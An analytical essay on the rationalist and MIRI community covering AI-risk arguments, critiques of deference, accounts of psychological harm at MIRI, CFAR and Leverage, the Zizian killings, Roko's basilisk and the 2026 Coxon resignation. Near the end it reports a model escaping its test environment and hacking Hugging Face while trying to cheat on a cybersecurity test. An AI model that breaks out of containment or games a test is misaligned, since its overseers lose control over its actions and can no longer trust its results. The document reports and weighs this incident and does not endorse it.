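Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the argument to the general public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the most prominent product of MIRI's turn to communication. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from building one, with controls on AI chips as strict as those on nuclear weapons.

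The Sequences prepared readers for a version of this claim over hundreds of essays, while the book had to make it in one volume. According to DT Next, Soares joked that Yudkowsky had written 300 per cent of the book and that he had written "another negative 200%". Yudkowsky trimmed his beard for the publicity tour and, citing "observer feedback", replaced his golden top hat with a newsboy cap.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended it. The newspaper's profile shows how far the book persuaded one informed and fairly sympathetic reader. The reporter put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, compared with the 99.5 per cent Yudkowsky gave when they first met. He saw essentially no chance of a treaty, because the Trump administration wanted faster progress and hundreds of millions of people used chatbots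 every day without obvious disaster. He still thought Yudkowsky and his co-author deserved some credit for their frankness.

Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize". By December 2026 there was no such treaty.

In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, interviewed Yudkowsky and others who fear superintelligent AI. This gave their argument publicity, but it is weak evidence that they changed his policy. Sanders had already called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, and much of his case concerned jobs and the power of the very rich.

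## Costs to thinking and to people inside the community

Many of the Institute's recruits had read the same essays, and some worked, lived and socialised together. This helped them find colleagues and understand one another quickly. It also made shared mistakes harder to notice, and someone who fell out with an employer could also lose their home and friends.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, which badly frightened some readers. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that they should not trust his estimate more than one from any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel takes the danger very seriously, but he worried that excessive certainty of doom would make people anxious, lead them to neglect other risks, and put off recruits.

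His evidence was a list of predictions. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that by 2010 the world would have the nanotechnology he feared. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would overtake humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers creating such an AI in a basement. He thought that once it had nanotechnology, it could plausibly increase the world's economic output by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. He pointed out that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte, and that humans achieve far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Garfinkel found these reasons much too weak for such an extreme forecast. They suggest the design of a mind might be short, but not that a small team could find it without the enormous computing power and data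 that today's AI systems have needed.

Garfinkel also criticised an argument that Yudkowsky used in 2016, based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about consistent choices. Yudkowsky argued that a very capable AI that chooses consistently will act as if it is maximising some quantity, and so will pursue a goal with great determination. But almost any behaviour maximises something; a machine that sits idle all day, for example, maximises its idle time. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that an AI would gather resources or resist correction.

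Garfinkel admitted that the list was one-sided. He had deliberately picked bad predictions, had not read some of the documents in full, and took his two clearest examples from when Yudkowsky was in his early twenties or younger. Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky had disowned it mainly because it underestimated how hard it is to make AI safe, and had not acknowledged a habit of overconfidence. After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should have either dropped his general claim about deference or defended it better.

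One commenter agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought people should correct for this and still give his ideas a lot of weight. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure of each of ten unusual ideas, and only four turn out to be right. That is a poor record for a forecaster, but if nobody else would have taken those four seriously, a funder looking for neglected projects would do well to listen to him. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but not to adopt his estimate of the probability of extinction.

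Some members of the community treated Yudkowsky's opinion as a standard. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) describes one example. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, doubted that human-level AI was near, and she recalled someone telling her that she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question. She also remembered Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, complaining that Michael Vassar was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood the worry to be that people would stop agreeing on who their leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias, because Vassar's influence only lowered people's opinions.

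Yudkowsky does not seem to have sought this kind of authority. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky kept his distance from community projects and surrounded himself with people who disagreed with him. Brennan, a community member who interviewed ten people associated with its troubled groups, saw another cause of deference. People who decide that ordinary experts are wrong, but can't do better alone, may look for someone who seems to know more. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

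### Similar people and private research

Most people who answered LessWrong's surveys were young men, and many worked in or studied computer science. People this similar are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If ten people's errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to about a third of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of, for illustration, 0.5, the typical error of the average is still about three quarters of one person's. Averaging the estimates of a thousand people from the same group would barely reduce it further.

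A private vocabulary cut the community off further, as when Yudkowsky wrote about "volition" without drawing on what philosophers had written about informed desires. According to Brennan, the community's advice on how to think gave newcomers no techniques beyond those in a first course in statistics and a good workbook on cognitive behavioural therapy. Taylor knew of nobody at MIRI who thought Immanuel Kant worth reading for their research. She argued that people who believe their group has a unique place in history learn less from everyone else.

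The most harmful of the shared assumptions may have been about how AI would work. Yudkowsky expected programmers in a basement to write an intelligent program, but companies went on to train neural networks on huge amounts of data. Few people saw this coming in 2008. Garfinkel noted that even Hanson, whose emphasis on computing power and content has held up better, was not imagining anything like modern neural networks. MIRI's long focus on idealised agents is harder to excuse after 2012, when neural networks began to improve quickly and outside reviewers came to doubt its agenda. MIRI's leaders kept that focus because they thought nobody could reliably set the goals of such networks, but their choice left most of MIRI's researchers with little experience of the systems whose goals people would have to set.

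MIRI's secrecy also removed some internal checks. By Taylor's account, managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a refusal to answer might reveal that a project was secret. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could put them in touch with anyone doing something similar. Colleagues on unrelated projects therefore had no chance to notice mistakes.

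### Who could disagree

Public disagreement was common, starting with Hanson's on Overcoming Bias. Garfinkel questioned the standard arguments for AI risk at length in a July 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), which FHI put on its website. People also changed their minds. According to Garfinkel, many researchers who once expected AI to take off very suddenly no longer find the case for it convincing. MIRI's leaders gave up on their main research project.

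Staff seem to have found it harder to disagree than did outsiders such as Hanson, who had tenure, and Garfinkel, who did not work for MIRI. Taylor says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion among rationalists could bring it sooner. She found this especially hard to challenge because she did not feel free to discuss the limits themselves.

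When Taylor finally published her criticisms in October 2021, LessWrong's readers at first voted her post up to more than 200 points. Scott Alexander then wrote a long comment disputing her explanation of events. Taylor (2021) reported in *Occupational Infohazards* that by December her score had fallen to 61 and his comment had 382 points. Readers may have followed the more famous writer, or Alexander may have given them information that changed their minds. Either way, the early votes show that many of them were willing to reward a harsh account of MIRI.

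### Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI, and at first she loved it. The atmosphere changed early in 2017. She remembers a prominent researcher persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's leaders revising their forecasts. Colleagues told her she was endangering the world just by talking openly about AI in general terms. She took on more and more responsibility, until she felt that solving the problem was her job alone.

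In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic breakdown, which involved psychedelic drugs. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers, and for several days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then two weeks in a halfway house. She connects the breakdown with her work, because for over a year people had encouraged her to think that something as simple as a blog post could destroy the world. Yudkowsky had warned in 2009 that the idea of Friendly AI carried risks to mental health.

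Taylor counted at least three other people in the immediate circle of MIRI and CFAR who had entered psychiatric institutions, at least one of whom had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She also mentioned two suicides in the wider community, both connected with a breakaway group. She acknowledged that many of these people were not employees, which makes it hard to hold either organisation responsible.

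Taylor's other main complaint was about "debugging", conversations in which one person helps another find and remove psychological obstacles. Salamon did much of it, and Taylor said that senior people debugged junior ones but seldom the reverse. Taylor had heard that at CFAR these sessions got mixed up with disputes over who should leave the organisation. If this is right, people who admitted a weakness might have been talking to someone with a say in whether they kept their jobs, which is not usually a risk with a therapist.

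Taylor wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and that she did some of her best research there. She did not claim that it was worse than an ordinary employer. Her former employer replied that he believed she was reporting her memories truthfully. Others corrected details. A CFAR instructor had once told Taylor that the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk, but Salamon said that only some people had this plan and that staff usually accepted those who did not want to change themselves.

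Alexander, a psychiatrist, alleged that most or all of the people in these cases had been involved with Vassar, the Institute's former president, or with the breakaway group. He said that Vassar persuaded people that MIRI, CFAR and society in general were corrupt, and that some of them took large amounts of psychedelic drugs. He admitted that he had no hard evidence for all of this, and Vassar disputed it. After they talked, Alexander reported that they agreed only that several related breakdowns had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, which included some people Vassar had influenced, though Vassar might not have been central to it.

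Taylor replied that Alexander's position was inconsistent. If a few conversations with Vassar could cause psychosis, then people at Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, were not silly to worry about one mind harming another. If conversations could not do this, the case against Vassar failed. Alexander conceded some inconsistency, but said he preferred it to settling on a tidy answer too soon.

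Her argument is weaker than it looks, because psychosis has ordinary causes that don't require anyone to have a special power of influence. Taylor had taken psychedelics, gone days without sleep and lived in fear of the people around her, and any of these can help bring on a breakdown in someone prone to one. A belief that the world is corrupt could then make the breakdown worse by keeping the person away from doctors. But the same reasoning counts against blaming one man. A pseudonymous commenter said that at least four people who had worked with MIRI or CFAR became psychotic without having listened to Vassar's views. Someone who knew CFAR well replied that they did not know who these four were, and called several of the commenter's other statements false.

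### Leverage Research

Taylor wrote her post in response to an account of Leverage by a former member, Zoe Curzi. Leverage was an independent organisation led by Geoff Anders that studied psychology and, like MIRI, hoped to save the world. Curzi said a supervisor had told her Anders was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived, "better than Kant". She also said that trainers did intense psychological work on people they lived with or whose funding they decided, and that there was an informal agreement not to criticise the organisation after leaving.

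Brennan's interviewees described how Leverage's Connection Theory, which claimed to show how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, began as an ordinary theory and became much stranger. Staff drew charts of one another's minds. They also practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them, and end the relationship.

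When the theory failed to explain everything, some researchers turned to massage-like "bodywork" and began to think that harmful mental processes could pass between people through tiny changes of expression. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Some later came to believe in the occult, and rival factions fought each other with rituals. According to Brennan, the same people were both victims and perpetrators in the worst groups. One trainer who broke others down in six-hour sessions was put through such sessions herself, and they gave her panic attacks that kept her from sleeping.

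Members' experiences varied widely. The groups that did practical work, such as starting a cryptocurrency, were generally healthier than those that spent ten hours at a time on each other's psychology. Because the groups kept their research secret from one another, the healthier ones could do little to restrain the rest. Leverage was also reluctant to dismiss anyone, so it moved people from group to group even when they were suffering or hurting others. Taylor reports that one former member credits Anders with ending the original organisation once he realised he had lost control of it.

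The community has argued about whether MIRI and CFAR were different from Leverage. The writer Aella thought that established rationalist groups had norms that prevented similar problems, which Taylor called "definitely false". Taylor even preferred Leverage in one respect, because its members could discuss strange experiences openly while people around MIRI told her she was crazy. Alexander replied that doctors are right to treat psychosis as an emergency, and that telling a patient the demons are real does not help. Medical practice supports his view. Another respondent guessed that a random observer would be at least ten times more horrified by life on Leverage's psychology team in 2018 and 2019 than by that of a typical MIRI or CFAR employee. This seems to have been an informal impression, but it fits Brennan's finding that CFAR mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about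 an hour each.

### The Zizians

The most serious allegations concern a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, writes that LaSota studied computer science, spent a lot of time on LessWrong and moved to the Bay Area intending to save the world. She and her friends came to regard CFAR as corrupt, and in 2019 they protested in masks at one of its events. The press calls them the Zizians, a name LaSota rejects. Her lawyers say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

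ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that authorities have linked six deaths to the group. Two of the dead were members. One died during an attack on a California landlord, and the other died in a January 2025 shootout on a Vermont highway. The other four were the landlord, who was killed later; David Maland, a Border Patrol agent who died in the Vermont shootout; and Rita and Richard Zajko, another member's parents, who were shot at home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022.

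The table covers the cases in Pennsylvania, Vermont and Maryland. The entries are accusations by prosecutors, not findings by a court.

| Defendant | Charges | Response and latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Zajko | Pennsylvania: murder, burglary and conspiracy over her parents' deaths | Denies involvement; prosecutors announced the charges in June 2026 |
| Teresa Youngblut | Federal, Vermont: murder of David Maland | Pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty; no hearing date as of July 2026 |
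| Jack LaSota | Federal, Maryland: illegal possession of a gun by a fugitive | Will represent herself, as of November 2026 |
| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Maryland: trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs | Pending in June 2026 |

Zajko is also charged with supplying the gun that killed Maland. The prosecutor in the Pennsylvania case told reporters he was certain she was in her parents' house and had arranged their deaths (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). But he did not claim to know whether she had fired the shots or who had helped her. She has suggested in court papers that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

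*Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that Youngblut's lawyer said he had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it. He feared that officers might delete material from their private phones. In LaSota's federal case, a judge had agreed by June to the defence's request for an assessment of her mental competence. The latest news is that she has been allowed to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

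### Did the ideas cause the harm?

Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. Many scholars of abusive groups think that isolation, lack of sleep and a manipulative leader cause the harm, and that beliefs are mostly excuses, but Brennan disagrees in this case.

Suppose a person loses 10 points by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting it. Someone who always gives in, and so receives ten threats, loses 100 points. If everyone knows that a person always fights, nobody gains by threatening them, so nobody does, and that person loses nothing. But this works only if others can predict the policy and let it influence them. A police officer or a landlord may act anyway, and a person who fights ten times loses 1,000 points. Always fighting is therefore a reasonable policy in some games between programs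 that can read each other's code, but disastrous as a general rule for life.

Brennan's main evidence is that members had argued for the theory for years before any violence. Brennan adds that the man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she could hardly have controlled him in person. The beliefs may therefore have mattered, but this evidence doesn't show that they were the main cause, especially while the accusations against him and others remain in dispute. The group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of its inner workings speculative. Many other people studied similar decision theories at MIRI's workshops without concluding that they should attack anyone.

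Brennan also gives more general reasons. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously and act on them even when this breaks convention, which is risky if the idea is wrong. They also tend to judge actions by their consequences, and preventing human extinction can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. At Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. They concluded that they should spend whatever time, money and emotional effort it took to help him. Former members accuse him of sexual abuse and of coercing people into taking drugs.

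### People already at risk

High stakes and a shared house did not always lead to harm. Mike Blume, the physics student who joined the Institute's house in Santa Clara in 2009, told Brennan that he had arrived after a depressed and dysfunctional period. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities working on AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks Blume fared better than some others because his housemates used his enthusiasm to help him learn useful skills.

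Many members of the harmful groups were also vulnerable when they joined. Some were unemployed, mentally ill or barely able to afford a room in the Bay Area, and some had lost their families' support because they were transgender. Brennan thinks the Sequences attract such people by seeming to promise that better thinking can solve all their problems. Part of the pattern is therefore due to who joined, since some of these people would probably have had breakdowns anywhere.

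Recruits' existing troubles are unlikely to explain all of the harm. Leverage's research groups drew on much the same recruits, yet the groups doing practical work were healthier. Troubled people may have preferred the psychology groups, which would weaken this comparison, but the trainer's panic attacks apparently came from the sessions themselves. People with savings and friends elsewhere could also leave more easily. When a group supplied its members' work, housing, friendship and therapy, leaving was much harder for those who most needed to leave.

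The Institute's recruitment plan persuaded far more people that AI was the most important issue in the world than the Institute could ever employ. Most people who can't get a job in AI safety find something else to do, but Brennan describes others who drifted between small grants or joined any project that seemed likely to help, including harmful ones. Some spent hours trying to fix their own minds, because they blamed their depression or poor concentration for keeping them from preventing human extinction. Leslie quotes a similar explanation of the Zizians from Salamon, who thought they had come to the Bay Area hoping to be main characters, found that they weren't, and decided "we're going to be the main characters anyway".

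### Are such groups more common here?

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups apparently did no harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Murders and abusive workplaces exist everywhere, but few involve an unusual philosophy. Taylor says San Francisco's start-ups regularly produce cult-like groups, and Brennan points to other Bay Area movements that became obsessed with the inner workings of the mind.

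A fair comparison between the rationalist community and similar ones would require the number of harmful groups per thousand members in each, and nobody seems to have counted. Even the size of the rationalist community depends on whether one counts only MIRI's small staff, the hundreds who went to meetups, or the thousands who read LessWrong.

Taylor counted four hospital cases, including her own, and how alarming that number is also depends on the definition. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand of this age enters a psychiatric hospital each year. Over three years, we would expect 0.6 cases in a circle of 200 people and 6 in a circle of 2,000. Four cases would be far more than expected in the smaller circle but unremarkable in the larger one. Taylor was describing people close to MIRI and CFAR, so 200 is probably closer to the circle's true size. But she noticed these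 cases because they were close to her own, and drawing a circle around known cases makes the rate look high.

Some precautions make sense whatever the true rate is. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends outside the community, and to choose projects with an external measure of success. Brennan also wants the community to tell newcomers honestly how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and to stop treating people who don't get one as if their lives were pointless.

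## The community's public reputation and the AI risk debate, 2012–2026

The deaths linked to the Zizians made national news in 2025, but reporters had been writing about the rationalist community's oddities since at least 2012. Many general readers probably first encountered the idea that AI might end humanity in one of these articles. Some may have trusted the warning less because of who was giving it. Others, especially scientists and officials, may have found it plausible but kept away to protect their reputations.

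### Early coverage and Roko's basilisk

In July 2012 Nitasha Tiku wrote a long feature on New York's LessWrong group for the New York Observer. She described the members' fear of superintelligent AI alongside their social lives, including an interest in polyamory (having several romantic relationships at once, with everyone's agreement). Many later profiles also combined these subjects, although a group's romantic relationships have no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

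One of the strangest stories about the community began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future AI that tries to do as much good as possible. Roko reasoned that the sooner such an AI existed, the more people it could save, so it might adopt a policy of punishing anyone who had known it was possible and had not done all they could to help build it. If people today could predict this policy, they would help out of fear. The threat would reach only those who had heard the argument, so reading the post might be dangerous. The idea became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

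Roko drew on the kind of decision theory the Institute studied, in which an agent can gain from having a policy that others predict. But the argument has several gaps. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change how hard they worked, so it would waste resources unless those people had correctly predicted the policy and acted on it. Nobody can predict in such detail what an AI will do before anyone has designed it. An AI also gains nothing by threatening people who ignore such threats. And one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for having helped, much as critics of Pascal's wager point out that a different god might punish believers.

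Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later said that he had never thought the argument worked, and had been angry that someone would publish an idea they believed could hurt its readers. The deletion backfired by making outsiders curious, and many assumed that the site's leaders were afraid of the AI in the story. In 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the idea for Slate under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In 2018 the gossip column Page Six reported that a joke about the thought experiment had brought Elon Musk and the singer Grimes together.

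The basilisk is not part of the case for AI risk, which is about an AI whose goals turn out to be bad for people. Roko imagined an AI with good goals. Someone who had heard only of the basilisk could easily have thought it was rationalists' main fear.

### The New York Times and the "TESCREAL" paper

In June 2020 Scott Alexander took down his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a New York Times reporter, Cade Metz, planned to print his full name. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist and had kept his surname off the blog. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", appeared in February 2021. Metz presented the blog as a way to understand the people building AI, and described links between its readers and companies such as OpenAI. He also discussed the blog's tolerance of far-right commenters, and said that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, a writer known for linking race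 and IQ. Alexander replied that the post in question was about poverty, and that he had agreed with Murray on that subject.

Both sides had a point. A blog with influential readers in a powerful industry is a reasonable subject for a newspaper, but a reader could finish the article without learning why some of the AI researchers who read the blog were afraid of AI.

Politics was already affecting how people saw the community. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Tom Chivers's 2019 book about the rationalists, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that they were "caught in the crossfire of a much larger cultural war", with authoritarians on one side and "woke culture, call-out culture, or sneer culture" on the other.

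The most influential academic criticism came from the left. In April 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published a paper on what they called the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the movements motivate much of the race to build AGI.

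They also argued that engineers can't show an AGI is safe in the usual way, which is to state what a system is for and test whether it does that job under the expected conditions. An AGI is supposed to do anything, so nobody can write a complete list of tests. Gebru and Torres concluded that companies should build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead. This argument doesn't depend on their history of eugenics. Yudkowsky also wants companies to stop trying to build AGI, but he fears extinction, while Gebru and Torres are mainly concerned about present harms such as exploited workers and pollution.

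James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had replied in 2023 to earlier uses of the term, comparing it to a conspiracy theory that turns loosely related groups into a single force. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2024, also objected that the label blurs differences between the movements. For example, Gebru and Torres use the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's writings to illustrate cosmism, but he wants to build AGI, has disputed the Institute's arguments since 2010 and became one of the effective altruists' harshest critics in 2026. The paper is more convincing about the movements' shared history and funders than about their shared beliefs.

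Coverage in 2025 often compared the community to a religion. A New York Times headline that August referred to Silicon Valley's "techno-religion". In December nearly 500 people attended the community's winter ceremony in a Berkeley music hall, as Duncan recounts in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). A choir of 28 sang while the chandeliers went dark one by one, and the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience he did not think humanity was going to make it. Despite the bad publicity, the argument about AI risk still reached readers through a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in autumn 2025.

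### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced it to fewer than a hundred followers on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the post had more than 115 million views, and that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

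According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on, believing that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

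The Wall Street Journal's first report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also published, introduced Coxon as a Briton who had studied mathematics. It did not mention rationalists. Nine days later the Journal published a full profile, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). According to a summary of the profile, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. After Cambridge he joined London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and events venue. He told the Journal that he identified with rationalist thinking but rejected some practices associated with the movement, such as polyamory and veganism.

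Josh Marshall, a political journalist who founded Talking Points Memo, responded there the same day in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He admitted that he lacked the background to settle questions about AI. He thought the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism were a mix of absurd ideas, and it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who feared AI came from that world. But he added that their absurdity would not show that "AI is fine".

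Others were less careful. Musk called the affair a psy-op. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that the press had the story backwards, and that Coxon was a long-standing "doomer" who had entered the industry and then chosen his moment to speak, rather than a programmer who became alarmed by his work. As evidence, he cited Coxon's time at Newspeak House and a reported 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds effective altruism, though he called the exact figure "online gossip". He accepted that Coxon was technically able and probably sincere.

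Ian Duncan argued, in an essay published the day before Marshall's, that people had to understand who was giving the warning to judge how serious it was. Two days later a Chinese version appeared on the business site Huxiu, so this picture of the community soon spread well beyond America. Gyges gave the most extreme portrayal in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), claiming that everyone else in the field was "in effect, a smokescreen" for Yudkowsky's circle. These essays are good evidence of the community's reputation, but not of the facts they allege.

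### Discounting a witness and rejecting an argument

Marshall's response combines two judgements that are easy to confuse. It can be reasonable to give less weight to several people's warnings because they all come from the same community. But concluding that an argument is false because of where it came from is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy.

A shared background can remove most of the force of apparent agreement among experts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI is a serious threat to humanity, or odds of 1 to 99. Five experts then give a warning, and each warning is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. If the experts reached their views independently, the listener should multiply the odds by 3 five times, which gives 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71 per cent. If four of the experts were only repeating the first, the listener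 should multiply by 3 once, which gives about 3 per cent.

But a listener who ignores all five warnings only returns to the starting estimate of 1 per cent. Going lower would require a reason to think that this community is *more* likely to give a warning when there is no danger than when there is. Its strange parties are not such a reason. Discounting the experts also doesn't affect any evidence that doesn't rest on their word.

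Hubinger's support is a good example of testimony to discount. He is well placed to know what Anthropic's researchers believe and whether the company has a plan. But he worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic, so he and Coxon had absorbed some of the same ideas. Their agreement about the probability of extinction is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had never encountered them.

Goertzel's objection is also partly right. We learn little from a warning that a person would have given whatever he saw inside the companies, and Coxon had known the argument for about ten years. But he had also spent three years making these systems more capable, assuming that governments would step in if necessary, so something seems to have changed his mind about staying. He told the Journal that it was a summer of incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had escaped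 its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to an interview that The Bhutanese republished, the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

Anyone can investigate this incident without trusting Coxon or knowing where he used to live. OpenAI reported it and had no obvious interest in making its own security look bad. The security experts in Hall's Scientific American article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, cited such incidents to argue that companies need tighter oversight, though they saw no cause for panic. The incident supports one step in the argument that a future AI would kill everyone, which is that companies cannot yet reliably keep a capable system inside the limits they set, but it does not prove the conclusion.

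Most people can't check every step of an argument about superintelligence, so the source matters more to them. They can reasonably worry that a close group has left out good counterarguments, as the rationalists did when they expected a small team to build AI in a basement. But that worry is a reason to look for independent experts, and it applies to everyone with something at stake. That includes Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the company that sells most of the chips used for AI. Huang called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible while admiring Coxon's courage.

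People's backgrounds are also relevant to who should have power over AI. Gyges's subtitle was "These people shouldn't make policy", which could be right even if the danger is real. Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), the Chinese version of Duncan's essay, makes this point more constructively. It accepts that Coxon may be sincere but objects that the people who assess AI systems and the people who build them belong to one small circle of acquaintances. It calls for mandatory disclosure of interests, independent replication of test results and outside oversight. Those who fear AI most should want these measures too, because they expect the worst consequences if an assessor who is friendly with the developers misses something.

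### The organised backlash

Within days of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and other company leaders called for a slowdown. A campaign against the people giving the warnings began almost as quickly. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after the resignation.

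Johnston, who is sympathetic to AI safety, found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, while others had no known link to the industry. His figures don't measure how common such views were on X as a whole, because he had searched for accounts that were promoting these attacks, but they show that people were using the community's reputation for political attacks. Gebru and Torres had linked the rationalists to eugenics, and now people on the right were calling the same circles woke, so critics evidently saw the community partly through their own politics.

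The White House reposted a Pentagon account's demand for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". This is the clearest case of officials using the movement's name against the warning. But the administration already favoured light regulation for economic reasons, and might have opposed new rules just as firmly if the warning had come from people unconnected to effective altruism.

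### How much did the reputation matter?

Direct evidence is scarce. The mathematics student's complaints of 2010 and the machine learning researcher's reaction to Yudkowsky's recruitment page in 2017 show that the reputation put some scientists off. The number is unknown because people who quietly stayed away left no record.

A good test would give randomly chosen people the same warning about AI and tell only half of them that its author belonged to the rationalist community. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The coverage of Coxon came close to a natural experiment, since the Journal left out his background on 8 September and described it on 17 September. But so much else happened in those nine days that even daily polls could not have isolated the effect of revealing his background.

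Polls suggest that any effect on the general public was limited. In April 2023 YouGov found that 46 per cent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, and most of them had probably never heard of LessWrong. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that the importance Americans attached to AI rose more in one week of September 2026 than in the previous year. Johnston thought the backlash was working "in many ways", but he had no measure of how many people it persuaded. The Blue Rose poll doesn't measure this either, because people can consider AI important while believing that the warnings are a hoax.

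Coxon's success also shows how much timing matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that "fear sells" and that Coxon had stumbled into a "new powder keg". If similar warnings from better-known people had attracted less attention, the speaker's reputation cannot have been the main factor in whether the public listened.

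The association did not always do harm. Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind Brexit, brought rationalist ideas into the British government. Bernie Sanders interviewed Yudkowsky in the spring of 2026, and around the start of September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

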